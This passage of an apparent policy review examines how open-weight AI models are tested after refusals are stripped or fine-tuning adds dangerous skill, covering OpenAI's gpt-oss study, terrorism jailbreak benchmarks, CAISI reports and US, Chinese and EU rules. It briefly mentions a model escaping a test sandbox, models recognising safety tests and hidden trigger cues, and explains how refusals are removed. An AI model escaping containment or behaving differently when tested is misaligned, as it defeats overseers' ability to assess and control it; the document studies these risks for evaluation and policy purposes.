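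Outside researchers produced most of the other evidence on altered versions, mainly by removing refusals. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports that two open models with refusals removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. There is much less evidence on how far extra training could raise an open model's skill in biology or hacking.

| Assessor | Models | Version without refusals | Version trained for a dangerous field |
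|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | Tested | Tested, for biology and hacking |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 (closed) | Tested | None reported |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open | None described | None described |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai | R1, V4, Kimi K2, Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2 | None reported | None reported |
| Google and Nvidia | Gemma 3, Nemotron-Nano | None mentioned | None mentioned |
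| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 | Tested | Not tested |
| Tech Against Terrorism | Llama 3.1 8B and others | Tested | Not tested |

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI wanted to estimate how dangerous gpt-oss could become if a skilled group retrained it. Wallace and colleagues imagined a group that had technical experts, the means to collect specialised training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then played the role of this group, using OpenAI's own training methods on a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

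The testers made one version that no longer refused, and others that they also trained for biology or hacking. The version without refusals complied with almost every unsafe request and kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA. An attacker could therefore remove the refusals without losing general ability.

OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI compared the altered models with o3, one of its closed models, which it had already judged to be below "High" in both biology and hacking. If retrained gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was probably below "High" too. OpenAI did not test the altered models with novices.

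This reasoning depends on OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was below the threshold, and the benchmarks do not show how far below it was. OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology.

### The biology results

The biology version could browse the web. For a fair comparison, OpenAI used a version of o3 that did not refuse.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against other open-weight models |
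|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (practical know-how that is hard to find in print) | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in laboratory protocols) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers about biological threats) | Worse | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench (failed experiments, from unpublished protocols) | Worse | Clearly better |
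| Four tests from SecureBio, on average | About level | 3–5 points better than R1-0528 with browsing |

On the Gryphon test, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer the questions. The retrained version scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%. Someone who saw only the first result could have concluded that gpt-oss contained no useful information about the subject.

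The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for this. This is somewhat reassuring, because a novice needs this kind of help when an experiment goes wrong.

OpenAI also used altered versions to check one of its safeguards. It had roughly halved several sources of biology material in gpt-oss's training data, but not in the data for its closed model o4-mini. After it trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the reduction seems to have achieved little. UK AISI had much better results with filtering in its joint research. Casper and colleagues suggest the details of how developers filter data may explain such differences.

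### The hacking results

Training gpt-oss for hacking made little difference. The retrained model did slightly better than the original on professional-level security puzzles, but the improvement was within the margin of error. It still did worse than o3. In the simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any task without hints.

Removing refusals could not help because the original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks. Web access did not help much, since browsing turned up useful information in only 4% of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools or stopping too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for this kind of work, so a little more training on hacking puzzles did not fix these weaknesses.

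An attacker could also let the model try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. That many attempts may be practical when searching a private copy of a program for flaws, but they would probably attract attention against a live system.

### Were the rival models altered too?

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking but did not retrain any of them. It used jailbreaks to get past their refusals on the Gryphon test. It also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently based on R1, to estimate what R1 could do with web access.

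Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that testing the rival models without retraining them underestimates their worst case. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little risk is therefore fairly safe on this point, because retraining the rivals could only have narrowed or removed gpt-oss's lead. But the results don't show how dangerous a retrained DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen model would be.

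SecureBio took part in the outside evaluations but did not test Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking because they came out after it had finished its tests. OpenAI also received feedback from SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and the testing organisation METR. Feedback can catch mistakes in a study's design, but it is weaker evidence than a second team retraining the model and getting the same result.

The "worst case" was also an estimate. OpenAI's specialised training sets were fairly small and left out some skills, including attacks on previously unknown flaws in real software, and its agent software was simple. A group with better data or tools might have got better performance from gpt-oss, particularly in hacking, where better agent software could address some of the weaknesses OpenAI saw.

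OpenAI's results were reassuring mainly because gpt-oss was not very capable by later standards. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued at the same pace. The same experiment on Kimi K3, which roughly matched Muse Spark on Meta's biology tests, could produce a very different result.

### Gemma, Nemotron, Mistral and other families

Casper and colleagues looked for similar tests in the documentation of ten popular model families. They took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released a general-purpose language model in 2025, and chose each one's most downloaded family. Only OpenAI's documents reported tests of altered versions.

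The other nine families included Google's Gemma 3, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano, Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.5, Microsoft's Phi-4 and IBM's Granite 3.3. None of the ten developers described training its model to resist tampering. Six described some selection of training data for safety, which Google covered in one to three sentences and Nvidia in a paragraph.

The researchers note that Google and Nvidia may have tested altered versions without mentioning it. Nvidia also publishes filter models called NemoGuard, but users can leave them out, as they can with Meta's Llama Guard. The review covers models released up to October 2025, so it does not show whether either company tested altered versions of later models such as Gemma 4.

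The review does not include the French developer Mistral, but Tech Against Terrorism ranked two Mistral models at the bottom of its July 2026 benchmark, alongside the two models without refusals. If a model seldom refuses, an attacker gains little by removing its refusals. Testing such a model as released is therefore a better guide than usual to how an altered copy would respond, though not to what further training could add.

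### Has another developer followed OpenAI?

Meta tested a version of Muse Spark 1.1 without refusal training, though that model is closed. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot compared versions trained with and without hacking material, but the accounts of that release mention no attempt to restore the lost hacking skill.

Z.ai has endorsed testing altered versions in principle. In the framework it wrote with Concordia AI in November 2026, it called worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". Tse and colleagues would allow a full open release only if the risk remained broadly acceptable for uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned copies as well as the original. They advise developers to repeat the relevant tests after any major change to a model's data, training or ability to use tools.

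The paper's example of good practice is Z.ai's own GLM-5.3, which outside security partners evaluated before the company published the weights. It is unclear from the description whether those partners removed the model's refusals or trained it for hacking, so readers can't tell whether Z.ai met the standard it had helped to write.

Among the government testers, CAISI tested no altered version of GLM-5.2, and UK AISI's published hacking results come from the weights as released. Removing refusals may make little difference to the hacking results, since GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 attempted the exploit tasks without it, but fine-tuning either model to attack networks could still raise its scores. In biology, testing either kind of altered version could change the assessment.

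### The safety gap in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5

Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI removed refusals from Llama and Qwen models. OpenAI did the same with gpt-oss but also trained it to be more skilled. The FAR.AI team's Safety Gap Toolkit estimates effective dangerous capability by multiplying accuracy by compliance, so a model with 70% accuracy scores 0.035 at 5% compliance and 0.665 at 95%.

Llama 3's biology results were similar. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%. Removing the refusals hardly changed accuracy.

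Accuracy rose with size, from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model. At 95% compliance, those accuracies would give effective dangerous capabilities of 0.52 and 0.81. Most of the original models scored below 0.05 on this measure regardless of size, because the larger ones were more accurate but also refused more reliably. The exception was the original Llama 3.3 70B, which complied more often than the others.

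Guessing alone earns about 25%, so the raw scores make the growth look smaller than it is. On a scale where guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, the smallest model's 55% becomes 40% and the largest model's 85% becomes 80%. By that measure, hazardous knowledge doubled from the smallest model to the largest, while raw scores rose by only about half.

Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Two families are too few to establish a general rule, and both had fairly simple safeguards. A model designed to resist tampering might have a smaller gap, though earlier attempts at such designs proved fragile.

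Fine-tuning lowered the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, and larger models lost less. Editing the weights to remove refusals had almost no effect on quality. The largest Llama model was too big for the toolkit, so the researchers fine-tuned a compressed copy separately and could not try the editing method on it.

Multiplying the two scores also assumes that the model is as accurate on the dangerous requests it accepts as on the harmless test questions. If dangerous requests are harder, the toolkit overstates the danger. OpenAI avoids part of this problem by grading long answers about biological threats, but few outsiders have such tests or the experts to write them.

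### Terrorism requests to altered models

By 2023, researchers had shown that fine-tuning could cut the refusal rate of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B to about 1%. By 2026, altered models were so easy to find that Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit, could test ones that others had made and published.

Its July benchmark covered 27 models, including two altered ones, and almost 2,500 requests based on real terrorist uses of AI. Each request was a single message in English. Across all the models, 57% of responses were full refusals. Another 15% began with a refusal but then gave the content anyway. About a third of responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find.

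When the testers changed only the stated reason for a request, average compliance rose from 17% to 42%. The altered models' compliance rates were higher, at 89% and 100%.

The organisation tested more than 130 models for a follow-up in October. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that three in five failed. A model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100 on the organisation's benchmarks.

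*3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that every model with its refusals removed failed. Most models failed anyway, so that alone does not show how much the alteration mattered. The comparison for Llama 3.1 8B is more informative, because Meta's original scored 97, well above the pass mark, and the altered version scored about 3. The altered version gave detailed answers about attacks, terrorist financing and radicalisation that the original had refused to give.

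The score of 3 reflects willingness more than skill, and Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024. But a small model runs on an ordinary computer, and many terrorist activities require much less expertise than making a biological weapon.

The organisation found more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face that advertised uncensored or unprotected models. These may include many copies of the same model. Hugging Face replied that it removes content that violates its policies, and warned that some of the organisation's recommendations, which include restricting the distribution of altered models, could harm open research. The objection has some merit, because researchers who study how safeguards fail also need altered models.

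Meta responded that its models undergo safety evaluations and that its policies prohibit harmful use. Neither point addresses the result for the altered Llama. Meta reported no tests of dangerous abilities in Llama 3.1 without its refusal training, apart from a phishing simulation, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to obey a usage policy.

The Express Tribune reports that the researchers found one extremist chatbot but no other evidence that terrorists were using these models. In July, the organisation had counted more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, across at least 11 tools. Those cases show that attackers want AI help, but not that they need altered open models to get it. Use of a downloaded model is hard to detect, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

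A larger experiment suggests that the Llama result was not unusual. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) describes how the university's engineers worked with FAR.AI to test 21 popular open-weight models and defeated the built-in safeguards of every one.

### Reasons for not testing altered versions

Some developers and researchers have given reasons for leaving out all or part of this work. The most practical reason is limited resources. OpenAI did not retrain the rival models because it lacked the capacity for every comparison. Casper and colleagues add that nobody has the resources to test every possible alteration, since small changes in the training can affect the result.

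Cost is a good reason to limit the number of tests, but a weak reason for a large developer to run none. Removing refusals can be cheap. Casper and colleagues note that an attack that takes minutes and costs tens of dollars might defeat even a model built to resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning. A company that has just trained a trillion-parameter model has the hardware for this, and can avoid the work altogether by keeping a copy from before the refusal training. Malicious fine-tuning is more expensive because it requires specialists and suitable data. Cost is a stronger excuse for universities and non-profits, which may be unable even to load the largest models.

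The risk of misuse is a better reason to withhold methods than results. OpenAI considered whether its paper might help attackers, then described the training only in outline and kept the altered weights private. FAR.AI published its dangerous questions without answers. A developer that thought even its scores were too sensitive to publish could share them in confidence with CAISI or UK AISI.

A hospital or government planning its defences may depend on published figures. Publishing a very bad result could also direct attackers to the model most useful to them, though they can download the weights and find out for themselves.

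Developers also argue that a model is too weak to need the test. Meta made this argument about hacking and loss of control when it released Muse Glimmer, and OpenAI left self-improvement out of its gpt-oss tests because the model was far from the "High" level. OpenAI's hacking results give the argument some support, since extra training did little for a model that lacked the underlying skills. But its Gryphon result shows that a refusal can look like ignorance. A developer making this argument therefore has to measure ability with questions the model does not refuse, as Meta largely did for Glimmer's knowledge of biology and chemistry.

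Tse and colleagues accept simpler evaluations for models well below the frontier. That exception is reasonable for a small model that trails many others, but it is much harder to apply to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, which were among the most capable open-weight models when they came out.

Enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, which is a sound reason not to spend much effort on measuring refusals. Testers still need to measure ability, because refusal rates don't show how much retraining will raise it. In OpenAI's tests, retraining improved the model's ability considerably in biology and hardly at all in hacking.

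Commercial incentives may explain more than any of these arguments. Casper and colleagues observe that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models. A worst-case test can delay a launch or bring bad press, and a developer loses little by publishing nothing if its competitors publish nothing either. OpenAI's published result supported its decision to release gpt-oss. A company with a worse result would have had less reason to publish it, so the one detailed example may be more reassuring than a typical test would be.

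## Who had to test, and did results come before the weights?

CAISI has only once published findings on a model before its weights were public, when it reported on Kimi K3 about four days ahead. American law did not require Moonshot to wait for the results. China requires tests of public AI services, but these mainly cover the content the services produce. The European Union's rules come closest to requiring tests of altered versions of a model.

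| Model | Weights public | US government report | Report compared with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 days after |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 125 days after |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 40 days after |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days after |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 (preview) | 1 May 2026 | 7 days after |
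| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days after |
| Kimi K3 | Due by 27 July 2026; on Moonshot's service from 16 July | 23 July 2026, with UK AISI | About 4 days before |
| GLM-5.3 | 25 August 2026; launched 14 August | 17 September 2026 | 23 days after |

The long delay for R1 is weak evidence of how fast CAISI works, because the White House plan directing it to evaluate Chinese models came out only in July 2025. But the delay meant that people were already using the models when the findings came out. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing sites had grown by nearly 1,000% (about elevenfold) between January and that first report. Kimi K2 Thinking spread much more slowly. NIST counted less than 5% as many downloads in its first month as gpt-oss had in the same period.

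CAISI was quickest with V4 Pro, which it tested in the last week of April, but its report covered only ability and cost. The fuller assessment of GLM-5.2, which included tests of refusals, biology questions and agent hijacking, took 22 days. CAISI (2026) finished it on 8 July and published it nine days later. Neither assessment included fine-tuning the model, which would have taken longer.

A report can also go out of date when the developer updates the model. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro inference benchmarks* lists a general release of V4 Pro on 13 August, more than three months after CAISI's report on the preview. In December 2026, NIST's list of model assessments had no separate entry for the general release, and none for Kimi K3.1 Pro or Meta's Muse Spark Open. CAISI has agreements with American companies to test models before release, so it may have tested Muse Spark Open privately.

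### Did the Kimi K3 report change anything?

Moonshot offered K3 on its own service for 11 days before the weights were due, which let UK AISI and CAISI run preliminary tests. They found that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting exploits, but Moonshot then published the weights anyway.

The report gave Moonshot little reason to stop the release. It did not recommend a delay, and its main finding, that K3 was much worse at hacking than the best American models, could have reassured someone deciding whether to allow the release.

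Four days also gives defenders very little time to prepare. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview gave selected defenders a head start of months, because no open-weight model could yet do the same work. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic write that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before similarly capable models became widely available.

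K3's size slowed its spread somewhat. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* puts the download at 1.5 terabytes, which mainly suits organisations with a lot of computing power, although some developers reported running the model on clusters of consumer graphics cards. The licence restricts use by companies according to their revenue, which protects Moonshot's business but does not stop attackers.

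Three months after the report came out, Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of K3.1 Pro. It may have been responding to the government tests, but K3's escape from a test sandbox in August could explain the decision equally well.

GLM-5.3 offered a second opportunity to publish test results before the weights were released. Z.ai launched the model on 14 August but held back the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, using the time for safety tests with vetted partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company had promised the weights within two weeks, and noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that they arrived three days early. CAISI's report came more than three weeks after the weights.

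Z.ai published GLM-5.3's hacking scores at launch but, as noze points out, released the footnotes explaining how it had produced them only with the weights. Until then, outsiders lacked the details they needed to check the scores.

Fasano and colleagues later used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic's comparison, like CAISI's, was uneven because only one side had filters. The result still suggests that Z.ai did not require strong refusals before release. It could reasonably have decided that refusals mattered little in a model people can download. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) notes that Z.ai acknowledged it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model.

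### United States: instructions for the tester

President Trump's AI Action Plan tells CAISI to publish its evaluations of Chinese models, but it doesn't require the developers to hand over a model early, answer questions or wait for results before releasing it. Once the weights are public, CAISI can evaluate a model without the developer's cooperation, which is why most of its reports come after release.

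For American developers, the main instrument is an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier, worried that a similar policy could dull America's technological edge. The order works in three steps, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes them:

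1. Government agencies develop a classified process for measuring a model's hacking ability, and set the level at which it becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether its model reaches that level.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out reading this section as authority for a compulsory licence or permit.

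The sequence suits a closed model better than an open one. A closed model's developer can give trusted partners access first, watch what they do and widen access gradually. With an open-weight model, that stage has to end before the weights are released, because afterwards everyone has the same access. Thirty days would still be useful, because it is longer than CAISI needed for GLM-5.2 and would leave some time to test a copy with its refusals removed.

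The threshold also depends on hacking alone, so a model could fall below it and still be dangerous in biology, where OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss made the larger difference. Because the measurements are classified, the public would not learn from them how a model performed.

In August, Axios reported that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as they caught up with closed ones. Any such rule would be easier to apply to Meta than to Z.ai, because the US government could not make a developer in Beijing submit a model for testing. It could still restrict what American companies do with a Chinese model.

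Reuters reported in early December that Meta, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and two other American companies have also agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The four named companies all publish open-weight models, so the auditors could examine how each one decides to release a model. But the companies only have to hire the auditors by that date, which is 11 weeks after Meta published the Muse Spark 1.2 weights. No Chinese developer is part of the agreement.

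### China: tests of public services

China has had compulsory rules for longer. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. They require a company to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the Chinese public a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers the major chatbots.

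A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee shows what such an assessment involves. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medical advice. A company prepares a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, plus at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

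That second limit sensibly protects against a model that refuses everything. But these evaluations test the safeguards of a whole service, including its filters, and do not test for dangerous abilities in hacking or biology.

The measures also exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. Offering a public service triggers the assessment, so putting weights on Hugging Face does not by itself require one. But DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai also run public services, and the assessments for those may affect how they train their models. This could partly explain the political censorship that CAISI found in DeepSeek's weights.

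### The debate in China about open release

Some observers expect Beijing to restrict open releases. Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post in July that researchers saw China weighing the security risks against an innovation strategy that relies on open models. One of them, Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego, thought China might conclude, as the United States did, that models like Mythos are too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

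President Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month gave support to both sides. Xi called for China to "encourage open source and openness", which some people took as a commitment to open weights. Webster (2026) disagrees in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. Xi also called for "security and controllability" and better protection against loss of control, and the phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 government plan, which predates modern language models. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

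China currently gains a lot from openness. Webster lists the prestige from DeepSeek's success, the spread of Chinese technology through other countries' products, and possible business for Chinese cloud companies. Open release also suits start-ups that have too few advanced chips to serve every customer while training their next model. The models' low prices put pressure on American companies, which may appeal to officials who resent US chip controls.

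Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end this. Someone in China who used an open model to organise protests would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor messages. Running the best models at full capacity can also take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible trigger, though evidently it had not yet been enough, and on this point cites the joint report's reassuring result for Kimi K3. GLM-5.3's weights came out eight days after Webster's article, and CAISI's and Anthropic's measurements of that model weakened this reason for calm.

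Webster infers that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable, since the government could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. That is probably right, but it does not show that they tested the models for dangerous abilities. They may have relied on the developers' assurances, or not looked closely at all.

### European Union: the nearest thing to a duty to test altered versions

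The EU's AI Act applies to developers who put a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. It exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless they pose "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find.

The act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common approximation for a language model is:

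training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, according to SemiAnalysis, so it would reach the threshold after training on about 34 trillion tokens. A threshold based on computing power will miss some capable models as training becomes more efficient, but the European Commission can also designate a model below it if the model's abilities justify it.

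The details of testing are in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories agree to use safeguards that are robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how they plan to release the model. They also agree to try as hard to draw out the model's abilities as a realistic attacker would, and the code mentions fine-tuning as one way to do so. For an open-weight model, a fair reading is that the developer should test altered versions. However, the code does not explicitly require a malicious fine-tuning test, so a developer could argue that something less is enough.

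Signing is voluntary. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, so it can use other means to show that it complies with the act. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model around the time of release, but they publish only a summary, and only where that helps to deal with the risks. An EU assessment could therefore exist before the weights are released, but the people who download them might never see it.

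The Commission has been able to enforce these duties under the act only since August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

The rules mostly don't apply to people who alter a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model at the 10²⁵ threshold, a third is about what DeepSeek used to train V3, at an estimated cost of $5.6 million. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that computing power. The original developer's tests therefore matter more, because nobody is likely to have to repeat them later.

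### The House committees' warning about ordinary tests

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models on 20 November 2026. The committees had spent seven months examining why American companies use these models. They requested documents and received briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that companies choose them because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best.

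One of their five findings is that Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Neo Research's results on models that recognise a safety test support part of this. A developer could also train a model to misbehave only in response to a rare cue, which testers would be unlikely to find by chance. But neither problem is specific to China, since the model that recognised Neo Research's test most often was American and any developer could plant a hidden cue. Testers would have to run the same searches on American models to learn whether the Chinese ones are worse.

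The committees also warn that someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. This is a problem for every assessment that relies on a model's name. A company might read CAISI's favourable hijacking results for GLM-5.2 without knowing that the assistant it bought runs on a different or altered model.

They are less convincing on the size of the gap. They write that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in critical areas. Their example is GLM-5.3, which Anthropic found comparable to a model announced five months earlier, but five months is not much less than six. The more important change is that a five-month-old model is now far more useful to an attacker than a copy of the best American model from early 2025 would have been.

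Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) lists several of the report's 12 recommendations. The committees want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and to keep them out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an American open-weight programme and an "AI bill of materials", a record of the models inside a product. The bill of materials would help most with renamed copies. Congress was already considering a bill with some of the same aims, which would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

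One argument against restrictions is that they also hinder defenders. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face and carried out roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards had led leading American models to refuse to help. Z.ai makes a similar argument for GLM-5.3, and offered to let open-source maintainers scan their code with a GLM model. Fasano and colleagues criticize the release but accept that defenders can benefit from it.

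Another objection is cost. The committees themselves concede that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative with the price and performance customers want, so a company that gave up Chinese models now would probably pay more or get less. But Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who welcomed the report, told Smalley that companies and utilities will always ignore security to save money at the start, which is an argument for making the decision for them.

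Restrictions on American buyers would also do little to stop attackers. The committees point to a series of breaches at South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A US procurement rule would not have kept that model from the attacker, though it could protect an American utility from hidden behaviour in its own software. These problems need different tests. Testers would check the utility's installed model for hidden cues and susceptibility to hijacking, but to assess the threat to the banks, they would need to know how much damage an altered copy could do.

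## How rigorous and how open are the published assessments?

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are the hardest any developer is known to have published for an open-weight model. DeepSeek published no tests of dangerous abilities for V4, and Z.ai published none for GLM-5.2. CAISI measured the general and programming ability of these two models and found both further behind American models than their developers' figures had suggested. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Meta got a D+ for risk assessment, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai each got an F.

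In the table below, "not published" means that no result is known to be public, although the assessor may have one. "Not done" means that the assessor's own account shows it did not run the test.

| Assessment | Version tested | Dangerous fields | Numbers | Compared with | Test conditions | Outside review | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 70B and 405B; version without safety training for phishing | Hacking; chemical and biological | Hacking only | People with web search; other models | As released; jailbreak; refusal-removed for phishing | Not published, but hacking tests have public code | Fine-tuning not done in the ransomware test |
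| Llama 4 (Meta) | Not published | Hacking; chemical and biological; child safety | Not published | Unnamed models, for hacking | As released; jailbreak; altered versions not published | Not published | Other languages; more than five images |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | Muse Glimmer | Chemical and biological; direct tests of hacking and loss of control not done | Six benchmarks | Other models | As released; altered versions not published | Not published | Developers should add their own protections |
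| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training | "Most severe" risks in Meta's framework | None in announcement | None in announcement | None described in announcement | None in announcement | Full report still to come |
| DeepSeek R1 | R1 with and without DeepSeek's filter | Refusals for 28 types of harm; dangerous abilities not published | Yes | Other models | As released; jailbreak; altered versions not published | Peer review for *Nature* | Fine-tuning could remove safeguards |
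| DeepSeek V4 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | CAISI, after release | None on safety |
| Qwen chat models (Alibaba) | Not published | Not published; Qwen3Guard tests cover only filters | Not published | Not published | Not published | Other developers' and researchers' tests | Not published |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Kimi K3 | Hacking | One score, three months after launch | Later Kimi and DeepSeek models | As released; altered versions not published | UK AISI and CAISI, before the weights came out | Not published |
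| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | CAISI, after release | Not published |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Nearly finished gpt-oss-120b, retrained | Biology and hacking, in the retrained versions | Yes | Human experts; o3; other open models | As released; refusal-removed; malicious fine-tuning | Tests by SecureBio; feedback from METR | Small training sets; simple agent software; rivals not retrained |
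| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | Preview weights | Hacking ability; safeguards not published | Yes | American models | As released | Not published | Hacking score estimated from part of the test |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | 8-bit version of the weights | Hacking ability; refusals in hacking and biology; agent hijacking | Yes | American and Chinese models | As released; jailbreak; refusal-removed not done | Not published | Attacks through prompts only |
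| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Kimi K3, before the weights came out | Hacking | Yes | American models; GLM-5.2 | As released | Joint work by two institutes | Preliminary; few tests |

### Long reports and severe tests

A severe test is one that a dangerous model would probably fail. A report's length is a poor guide to how severe its tests are. DeepSeek's safety appendix for R1 covers thousands of questions in 50 languages, but a model with extensive knowledge of pathogens could have done well on all of them by refusing to answer. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss and exposed biological knowledge that the original model's refusals had hidden.

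Developers may also do safety testing that they don't report when they release a model. An evidence sheet that the Future of Life Institute compiled in July 2025 lists "None" for R1 in every dangerous field, and notes that DeepSeek's 22-page technical report contained nothing on safety evaluations. But DeepSeek had collected some safety results by April. *Nature* published its results two months after the evidence sheet was compiled, when people had already been downloading R1 for eight months. DeepSeek may have done unreported safety testing on V4 too.

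Outsiders can check only part of CAISI's work. Eight of the nine capability benchmarks in its GLM-5.2 results table are public, so another laboratory could repeat most of those measurements. The 30 malicious hacking requests, the biology questions and the hijacking test are private. CAISI has good reasons to withhold them, because publishing them could help attackers and let developers train on the answers, but readers have to take most of the safeguard results on trust.

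### Two estimates for DeepSeek V4

By DeepSeek's benchmark figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's written estimate falls between the two, putting V4's reasoning three to six months behind the best closed models.

CAISI had reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score, so a faulty set-up is an unlikely explanation. The choice of tests is a better one. CAISI's own results show how much it matters:

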